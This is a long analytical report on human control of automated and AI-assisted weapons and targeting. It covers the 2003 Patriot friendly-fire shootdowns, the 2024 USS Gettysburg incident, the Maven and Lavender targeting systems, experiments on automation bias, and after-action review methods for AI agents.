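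### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This step was meant to give people another chance to check the target.

Eleven days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the official finding that operators at both batteries and a command centre mistook his jet for the missile. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had instead produced a false track where there was nothing. If the interference affected both radars, the second battery's report only repeated the first one's error. The interceptor's own seeker found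 no missile and detected White's aircraft instead.

The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it could. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewrite of an NBC report, relays Central Command's finding that soldiers violated the procedures for readying the launchers. The public summary gave no details of the violation.

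The standby rule was a sensible precaution, but it depended on someone remembering a setting in another vehicle. A sign at the battalion post showing each battery's mode might have helped. A safer design would have required a separate order to fire after the launchers became ready.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, saying there was enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. White's father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said that less than ten seconds passed between his son seeing the launch and the missiles destroying the jet. If so, the director had less than ten seconds to notice that something was wrong, work out what had happened and get an abort command through.

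### Training, vigilance and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry files, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

They traced the deaths to decisions made years earlier. The Army had gradually added automation to Patriot without working out what this left for people to do or whether they could do it. Training changed much less than the job. Crews learned to fight air battles much as they learned to set up the equipment, by practising fixed routines, and they passed if they performed the steps correctly. The Army's own inquiry criticised these "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important posts, and after 1991 it shortened their training.

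Crews worked in a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Hawley calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even with someone at the controls. Their training left the crews with only nominal control, and a better screen would not have fixed that.

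The soldiers who shot down the Tornado lacked practice at questioning the system's label for a target, and the RAF board noted that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They saw the symbol, ran their check and fired within about a minute. More alert soldiers with the same training might have fired sooner. Neither crew seems to have missed an alert, though vigilance is still part of the problem. Research on underload suggests that long quiet shifts dull attention, and Hawley thinks it unreasonable to expect people to monitor a machine reliably for hours.

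Hawley wants crews to train on hard cases so that they learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. The training can't simply make them suspicious, because a crew that hesitates over every track could let real missiles through.

He has a personal stake in this account because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and the shootdowns vindicated him. Many of the files his team used are classified, so the public cannot check them. But he also blames his own profession, and a separate inquiry reached similar conclusions about training and control.

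### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, conducted that inquiry and identified three shortfalls. The encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

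American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and 2 of them (18%) killed friendly aircrew. The loss rate per flight was low, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days and the two aircraft lost amounted to one per 20,500 sorties. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so there were more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile.

An operator about to fire needs something like the second figure, which reflects how often the system is wrong when it raises an alarm, not how often it harms a passing aircraft. Even 18% isn't quite the right number, because it leaves out false alarms that nobody fired on. Press accounts in the AI Incident Database describe operators seeing missile tracks that sometimes corresponded to nothing. A crew that has drilled only on genuine threats has no reason to expect false alarms.

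### Where people could have removed the causes

The causes of the two shootdowns span the whole lifecycle:

| Cause | Stage | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode built for a different kind of war | Requirements | Demand several points at which crews can influence an engagement |
| Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Design, mission planning | Narrow them to the weapons Iraq had |
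| Readying a launcher could fire it | Design | Require a separate order to fire |
| Trials had revealed misclassified tracks | Testing | Restrict the automatic mode until crews show they can catch the errors |
| Crews rarely practised false alarms | Training | Include ambiguous tracks and unannounced surprises |
| Rules allowed self-defence on the strength of the label and no IFF reply | Mission planning | Require a second source when there is time |
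| Flight routes ignored Patriot positions | Mission planning | Plan routes and missile coverage together |
| Close calls in 1991 changed little | After-action review | Investigate them and retrain crews |

The testing failure is the hardest to excuse. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified objects. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the people who wrote the training and tactics did not hear about it. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, but no test checked whether they could.

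HSI specialists were supposed to catch this. MANPRINT, the Army's HSI programme, had assessed Patriot since the mid-1980s, but its reports concentrated on controls, symbols and questionnaires even as the operator's job turned into supervision. When trials revealed human errors, officials often set them aside as training issues to fix later, but never fixed most of them.

The RAF board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado. Better routes or a wider view of the airspace would only have made it less likely. Repairing IFF would not have removed the false track that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case, though it might have warned the crews that a friendly jet was nearby.

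### The case for automation

In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) argue that modern air threats are too fast and complex for crews to manage without automation. People who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Patriot's record in 2003 supports the argument. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

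Defenders of the system can also blame identification and procedure. Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its failed IFF, and a person who took longer to decide could have made the same mistake, given the same symbol and no IFF response. This argument is persuasive for the Tornado, since the Patriot crew decided to fire. It is less persuasive for the F/A-18, because in semi-automatic mode the order to ready the launchers would not have launched a missile.

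The argument that engagements happen too fast for human checks also has limits. If the RAF's estimate is right, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had time for at least one more check. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not have saved White, because the batteries were already in a mode for ballistic missiles.

Restricting Patriot's authority to fire also carried a risk. After White's death, the Air Force took away that authority even in self-defence and required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested against an attack.

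### Whether the fixes lasted

The RAF's reviewers called for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Britain was implementing these changes by May 2004. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radio for battalion posts, better classification software and revised procedures.

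The Army then tested a major software update meant to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions behind them were still far too frequent. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and testers rewrote parts of the trial to work around this. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

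The rules partly explain this. The programme manager had to produce a plan to fix any equipment fault found in testing, and an independent evaluator monitored progress. But the evaluator judged that he had no authority to demand a plan for fixing training faults from the commands that trained the crews.

By 2017 the results were mixed. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that Patriot can be wrong, adding oversight of decisions to fire, and teaching trainees to question its classifications. The Air Force still controlled the authority to fire. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in trials, especially when events did not follow the script.

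### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years after the Patriot deaths, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the carrier group with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

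The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that both the IFF and Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening, but the crew believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF had failed.

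The Patriot crew had also taken a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy. In 2003 the Tornado's equipment had failed, and the crew of the battery had no way to see that. The Gettysburg's equipment was faulty too, but people aboard had already seen it fail repeatedly, so better reporting could have warned those who had to decide.

The cruiser was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge the decision strongly enough. The strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

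Here the captain decided to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy relieved the captain of command. Keeping a person in charge of each shot did not prevent the error, because that person had false information and colleagues did not correct it.

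The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting software in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other warships use, and started 15 training initiatives. The IFF problem also affected other ships. It is too early to know whether these changes will last longer than the Army's did.

### What carries over to machine learning

In 2003, Patriot compared each track with criteria written by engineers, not learned from data, so investigators could find the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. A neural network trained on radar tracks has no such list to inspect. Engineers could retrain it with more examples of descending aircraft, but they would then have to test whether it had become worse at something else.

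The lessons about people transfer more easily. Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that users may not see the difference between automated and autonomous systems and may face very similar problems with both. A crew with no independent information cannot check a label well, whether it comes from a written rule or a neural network. And when threats are rare among thousands of harmless objects, a high share of any classifier's alarms will be false unless it is extremely accurate.

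Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot cases alongside three airliners that air-defence crews shot down: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. Because these cases involve different countries and weapons, the Patriot deaths are harder to dismiss as one army's mistake. However, a collection of disasters cannot show how often crews catch the machine's errors, because successful interventions seldom lead to a public inquiry.

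Machine learning makes training harder. Patriot's instructors could have taught crews that a descending aircraft might look like an anti-radiation missile, and the lesson would have stayed true until someone changed the software. Puscas expects operators of systems that keep learning to need additional training to maintain an accurate idea of how those systems behave. A force that retrains its model every month would need to find each new version's typical errors and practise handling them with its crews, or restrict the system until it had done so.

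## Use in operations: approving targets that AI has proposed

Patriot crews judged one radar track at a time, but headquarters staff who plan air strikes may have to judge hundreds of buildings and vehicles in a day, often from lists that software helped compile. Officially, a person still approves every strike, so this software counts as decision support and arguably falls outside Directive 3000.09. The best-known examples are the American Maven Smart System and Lavender, an Israeli program about which journalists and the military give conflicting accounts.

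### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took over. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it also proposes which unit should strike a target, with what munition and from which direction. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" and that commanders could now go from identifying a target to attacking it by clicking on a screen.

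Maven also saves staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to do the work of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

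A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and planners can approve a fixed target weeks before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that review time was "exceedingly small" but gave no figure.

Staffing gives a rough idea of how much time people can spend reviewing each target. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts have 160 working hours a day, which is just under ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets if they do nothing else. Two thousand people would have 16 hours per target. The larger team presumably spent much of its time collecting and copying information, which software does better, but some of that time also gave people a chance to notice mistakes.

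Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with worse results in snow. Engineers have changed the software substantially since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how it performed in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. By late November the Pentagon had not released its inquiry. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

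The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images described by Air Force Times. Press reports summarised by Just Security say the preliminary American finding was that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target records were out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but the people planning the strike never saw the note.

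Accounts of the software's part differ. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision. These accounts could all be true if a database held a wrong entry, the software turned it into a proposal, and someone approved it.

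Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem, because its check drew on evidence the software had already used. An officer would probably have approved the Minab strike even after an hour rereading the record, but spending five minutes on the school's website might have stopped it.

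### Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used the programs Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected militants. Most of what the public knows about Lavender began with an April 2024 investigation by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said some officers spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though an internal check had found that about 10% of the names were wrong.

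The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the report that reviews lasted only seconds was probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post article and attribute Lavender's results to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept under their rules of engagement.

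These versions differ on where the fault lies. If officers had only 20 seconds to check each name, their control was nominal. If commanders knowingly accepted a low level of confidence, they had a great deal of control and used it to tolerate more mistakes. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 names would be 3,700 people, and whoever set the threshold would have had more influence on that number than any officer checking names one by one.

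*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that both Israeli programs could in principle pass the legal review that states conduct before adopting a weapon. It attributes the problem to how forces use the programs, especially the speed and the number of targets. A review conducted before anyone has decided how many names a day the software will supply can easily miss this. A review can also become outdated, as with Maven, which operators turned from a tool for analysing video into one for targeting.

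### How someone can approve every strike and control little

Suppose a headquarters has enough aircraft for 50 strikes a day. Its software examines 10,000 objects and shows the staff the 200 it ranks highest. An officer checks the top 50 and rejects five, so the software replaces them with numbers 51 to 55. The officer approves those too and has now authorised all 50 strikes.

But the officer never saw 9,800 of the objects, did not choose the ranking criteria, and had no say in whether there should be 50 strikes. The five rejections changed a tenth of the day's list. If an engineer adjusted the ranking to favour command posts over rocket launchers, most of the list might change, and the officer would see only another 50 plausible targets.

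Developments Today, retelling an article in Breaking Defense, says a final approval is weak because the software has already shaped the commander's picture of the situation and narrowed the options by the time the request appears. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September.

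Three of the NATO group's dimensions of control are enough to show where each system is weak:

| | Maven in Iran | Lavender in Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Short by outside accounts, but planners could study fixed sites before the war | About 20 seconds for some names, by a report that the military disputes |
| Understanding | One screen joins many sources, but a reviewer may not see how old a record is | An officer would need to know why a person scored highly and how often such scores are wrong |
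| Choice | Officers can reject a proposal, but the software ranks the alternatives | Officers can reject a name, while commanders decide what score is high enough |

The clearest failure at Minab was in understanding. The target was a building that could not move, so reviewers could have taken longer over it, and the evidence they needed was public. With Lavender, the main question is whether reviewers had enough time, and the answer depends on whether the anonymous officers or the military described the reviews correctly. Whether reviewers had a real choice is the hardest to judge from outside, because a high approval rate can have several causes.

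### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers cannot insert wrong targets into a real campaign to see whether officers approve them. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) instead gave a simple identification task to 1,000 adults from each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, after they answered, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep their answer or switch.

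They switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The switching rate after AI advice also fell as practice scores rose, from more than 25% for people who got every practice round wrong to 18% for those with a perfect score.

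The study supports the idea that a short introduction to AI could make people more inclined to defer to it, but how often participants switched is a poor measure of automation bias, because it counts those whom good advice corrected along with those whom bad advice misled. The low figure for the most knowledgeable people also rests on few participants, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86. In one result that does concern accuracy, people who had done badly in practice used the AI's advice correctly more often as their background in AI increased, rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

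#### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where a careful participant could tell from the picture whether the AI's advice was right. Across all of these rounds, including those where the advice was correct, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. In only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

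Military training may explain some of this large gap, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the adjustment, which takes practice scores into account, but the adjustment cannot remove every difference between cadets, whom West Point selected, and civilians, whom pollsters surveyed three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

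They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and treat this as a sign of "algorithm aversion", or undue distrust of software. The figure probably exaggerates the distrust. The 516 rounds counted for the cadets almost match the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start. Those cadets had no reason to switch answers, but would have been counted as rejecting the advice.

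#### From the experiment to a headquarters

The experiments may overstate the danger because nobody would die if a participant was careless, but they probably understate it in two other ways. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer who opens a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first. Half the advice was also wrong, which gave attentive participants reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Improving Maven's accuracy could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

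Because the participants were cadets, Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with mid-career officers and sergeants. They describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but held cautious views on how forces should use and oversee it. These attitudes are encouraging, but the Patriot crews might have expressed them too, so they may not predict how operators will behave.

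### The military case and the critics' answer

Commanders value these systems mainly for speed. In the Iran war, Maven reportedly gave them information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days to get. That speed can determine whether a force hits a mobile missile launcher before it fires and leaves, but it matters much less for a fixed target such as a building.

Software can also search more widely than people. In 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his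 claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

The humanitarian argument is that better information could reduce civilian deaths. People acting on their own judgment also make terrible mistakes. Kahn and colleagues point out that when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Software could arguably have caught the error at Minab too, since a program can compare thousands of sites with maps, websites and old satellite images overnight.

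Airwars found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm after American forces began using it in Somalia in December 2017, and reports that harm increased. Other parts of the campaign may also have changed, so the increase does not show that Maven caused it, but it is a reason not to assume a humanitarian benefit. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

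Critics also argue that forces use the time they save to strike more targets. Suppose software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from two hours to ten minutes. A team of 20 that could prepare 80 targets a day can now prepare 960. If 2% of the proposals are wrong in both cases, the number of wrong ones rises from one or two a day to about 19, even though the software is as accurate as the people it replaced. The team could instead keep preparing 80 targets a day and spend the extra hour and 50 minutes checking each one.

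Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran, but the war was still going on in late November. The critics' argument is weaker when delay leads to deaths on the force's own side, as when the target is a launcher about to fire.

### What language models add

Claude, Anthropic's language model, became part of Palantir's system in late 2024. Klare reports that commanders could then ask the system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI.

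It is unclear how much Claude decided. The Decoder says that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a point of interest works much like a proposed target if it is ranked and paired with a suggested weapon before an officer sees it.

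A reviewer can compare a label such as "truck" with a picture. Whether a target should rank twelfth or fortieth on a list is far harder to check, because strategic importance is a judgment that no photograph can settle. Errors are also harder to spot in fluent prose. Kahn and colleagues note that AI now tends to fail by producing something plausible but false, and a reviewer reading a tidy summary of the Minab record would have seen no sign that an analyst's note was missing from it. When the supplier changes, officers who had learned one model's typical mistakes have to start again with the next.

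### Remedies at the point of decision

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also draw on more public sources and must refresh planned targets before a strike. These changes address what went wrong, which a general warning about trusting AI would not have done. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself, and some defence officials remain worried about outdated records.

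Showing the AI's uncertainty is a common proposal, and the cadet experiment gives it some support. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, so they paid attention to information about reliability. Yet the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other, because the researchers had set its accuracy at random. A confidence score that nobody has checked against results could mislead officers in the same way. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs prompt people to question the output and verify it independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. For a target like the Minab school, the date of the last independent check would probably have been more useful than a confidence score.

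A second reviewer helps only if they can learn something the first did not know. Suppose each reviewer misses one wrong target in five. If they work from separate evidence, both will miss about one in 25. If they read the same outdated record, the second may miss everything the first missed, leaving the rate at one in five. A force could give the second reviewer only the location and recent images, and ask what is there before revealing the software's label. This would copy the part of the experiments in which participants had to answer before seeing any advice.

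Minimum review times are easy to write into orders and to audit. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or 21 people working one eight-hour shift each, and an hour per target would take 125 people. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who received AI advice switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a more obscured picture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. Forces could reasonably set long minimums for buildings and short ones for launchers about to fire. The order would also have to specify what to look up, because an officer can wait out the ten minutes without checking anything.

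Developments Today describes a proposal called "Synthesized Command & Control", in which commanders would state their preferences and limits beforehand and engineers would build these into the software that generates the options. This resembles setting advance limits for weapons that will be out of contact, except that a person still sees the result before a strike. The proposal has no test results yet, and a commander's intent can be vague or change overnight.

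In a narrow version, a commander could require the software to hold back any target within 100 metres of a building that public sources identify as a school until an analyst has compared old and new images. If the software had found the school's website, this rule would have stopped the Minab proposal from reaching the approval screen. It would also have delayed the strike on the naval base next door. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so a rule like this would probably have to come from the people who write the requirements.

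## After-action review: finding an AI system's faults after the mission

When a headquarters approves the wrong target, its staff need to find out why before the same thing happens again. The US Army developed the after-action review in the mid-1970s, mainly to improve soldiers' performance after training. Researchers at Oregon State University later adapted it for AI agents, software that makes a series of decisions by itself. Their version, After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), is for people who know the job well but have no training in AI.

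### From the Army's review to AAR/AI

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, describe the Army's procedure. A leader gathers data during the exercise and opens the session by restating its objectives. The group reviews what the commander intended and agrees on what happened. It then discusses why things went that way and how to improve, and finishes with a plan for future training. The leader asks open questions to draw out different points of view, since a radio operator may know about a late message that the commander never heard of.

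AAR/AI replaces the group with one reviewer and a facilitator, who explains the rules and what the agent is trying to achieve. For each decision under review, the reviewer then works through four steps:

1. Predict what should happen next.
2. Watch the agent and describe what it did.
3. Explain why, first from the replay and then with a diagram of the agent's reasoning.
4. Suggest changes, and decide whether to let the agent make this kind of decision in future.

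Predicting first makes it harder for reviewers to convince themselves afterwards that they had expected the result. The last step is the most useful for human control. A reviewer at the imaginary airfield might trust the software with a single drone in clear weather but not with anything that flies at dusk, and a commander could turn that answer into a limit set in advance.

In the first study, 11 students who knew strategy games reviewed an agent playing a custom version of StarCraft II. Many found that the questions kept their thinking organised. One saw no benefit, believing that experience with such games was enough to understand the agent. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the method helped people find more faults.

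### The experiment with 65 players

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested AAR/AI with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken an AI class. The researchers assigned 33 of them to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group by coin toss. Both groups watched the same agent lose the same game and saw the same diagrams of its reasoning.

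In the game, two AI players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. Before each purchase, the agent predicts its opponent's move, the resulting battlefield and its own chance of winning. The researchers picked two decisions that together contained ten known faults. In one, the agent predicted two new units from a building that could produce only one. In another, it put its chance of winning above 99% if it bought one marine and at 0.1% if it bought two.

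The comparison group described what the agent had done and then searched the diagram however they liked. The AAR/AI group also had to explain the agent's choice and suggest changes. They had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten known faults found | 23% | 8% |
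| Share of reports that matched a known fault | 18% | 12% |

Khanna and colleagues say that AAR/AI users were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when people read it as a ratio of probabilities. The average share of faults found was nearly three times as high among AAR/AI users, which is still a large improvement.

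They also each sent in about 11 reports that matched no known fault, compared with five or six in the other group. Some of these may have described real problems that the researchers had not listed, but an engineer would have to check them all.

The AAR/AI group spent longer on the task, which may explain part of their success. They did not report a significantly higher workload on the NASA-TLX scales, although 14 of the 65 participants skipped that questionnaire. The method combined extra questions, a fixed order and labels, so the experiment cannot show which helped most.

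### How far the game resembles a mission

The researchers made the task easier than a real review by telling participants that the agent would lose, choosing decisions that contained faults, and exaggerating some faults because people in early trials rarely noticed them. Participants still found less than a quarter of the faults on average, though they had only two hours for the whole session, including a long tutorial.

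Reviewers start without knowing which of the system's decisions were faulty. If the airfield software mislabels 2 alerts in 100, they need to review 149 randomly chosen alerts for a 95% chance of including at least one error. If they recognise an error only 23% of the time, as in the experiment, they need about 640 alerts for a 95% chance of catching one. At ten minutes per alert, the minimum that Khanna and colleagues set for each decision, that would take more than 100 hours.

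In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues tried to reduce this burden by having the reviewer look at the whole game first. In their example, an invented user called Jane sees on a timeline that the enemy began to gain an advantage at the 11th decision. She finds that the agent had predicted that the enemy would buy one unit, but the enemy bought nine, and the agent sent its reinforcements to the wrong place. She recommends more training on such situations. The example shows how the tool works, but it is not a trial with real users.

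A force that reviews only its visible failures will miss errors that happened to do no harm, so it should also review some ordinary decisions.

In the game, reviewers could compare the agent's predictions with the rules and with what happened next. An image classifier that labels a truck as a rocket launcher may offer no such prediction to check, and after a strike it may be impossible to establish what the truck was. The game also had no human supervisor, so reviewers can use AAR/AI to find faults in software's reasoning without learning whether an operator had the time or information to correct them.

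A tool from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helps people review both their own actions and those of an AI agent. In *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, Gu, Siu and colleagues (2025) had a person and an AI agent build a house together in the game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can replay video from both points of view and question GPT-4, a language model that draws on the agent's logs. The paper gives no evidence that the tool improves teamwork. It also cites a study in which a language model explained a robot's logs clearly but not always accurately, so a reviewer should check such answers against the log.

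### What the debrief stage asks for

The NATO lifecycle ends with a debrief that covers people and procedures as well as software. Boardman and McNeish want reviewers to check whether the system works as intended, whether people use it as intended, and whether procedures help them keep control. They doubt that reviewing one system at a time is enough. At the airfield, the radar software and a separate flight-tracking program might both work correctly while an operator wastes half the available time reconciling the two programs' maps.

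They also call for ways to report ethical concerns, misuse and loss of human control, within a culture that supports accountability. But accountability can discourage honest reports. An operator who admits to approving 30 alerts without looking at them gives reviewers valuable evidence, but also gives a commander grounds for punishment. A force could protect people who voluntarily report a loss of control, except when they may have committed a crime, and keep disciplinary inquiries separate from the debrief.

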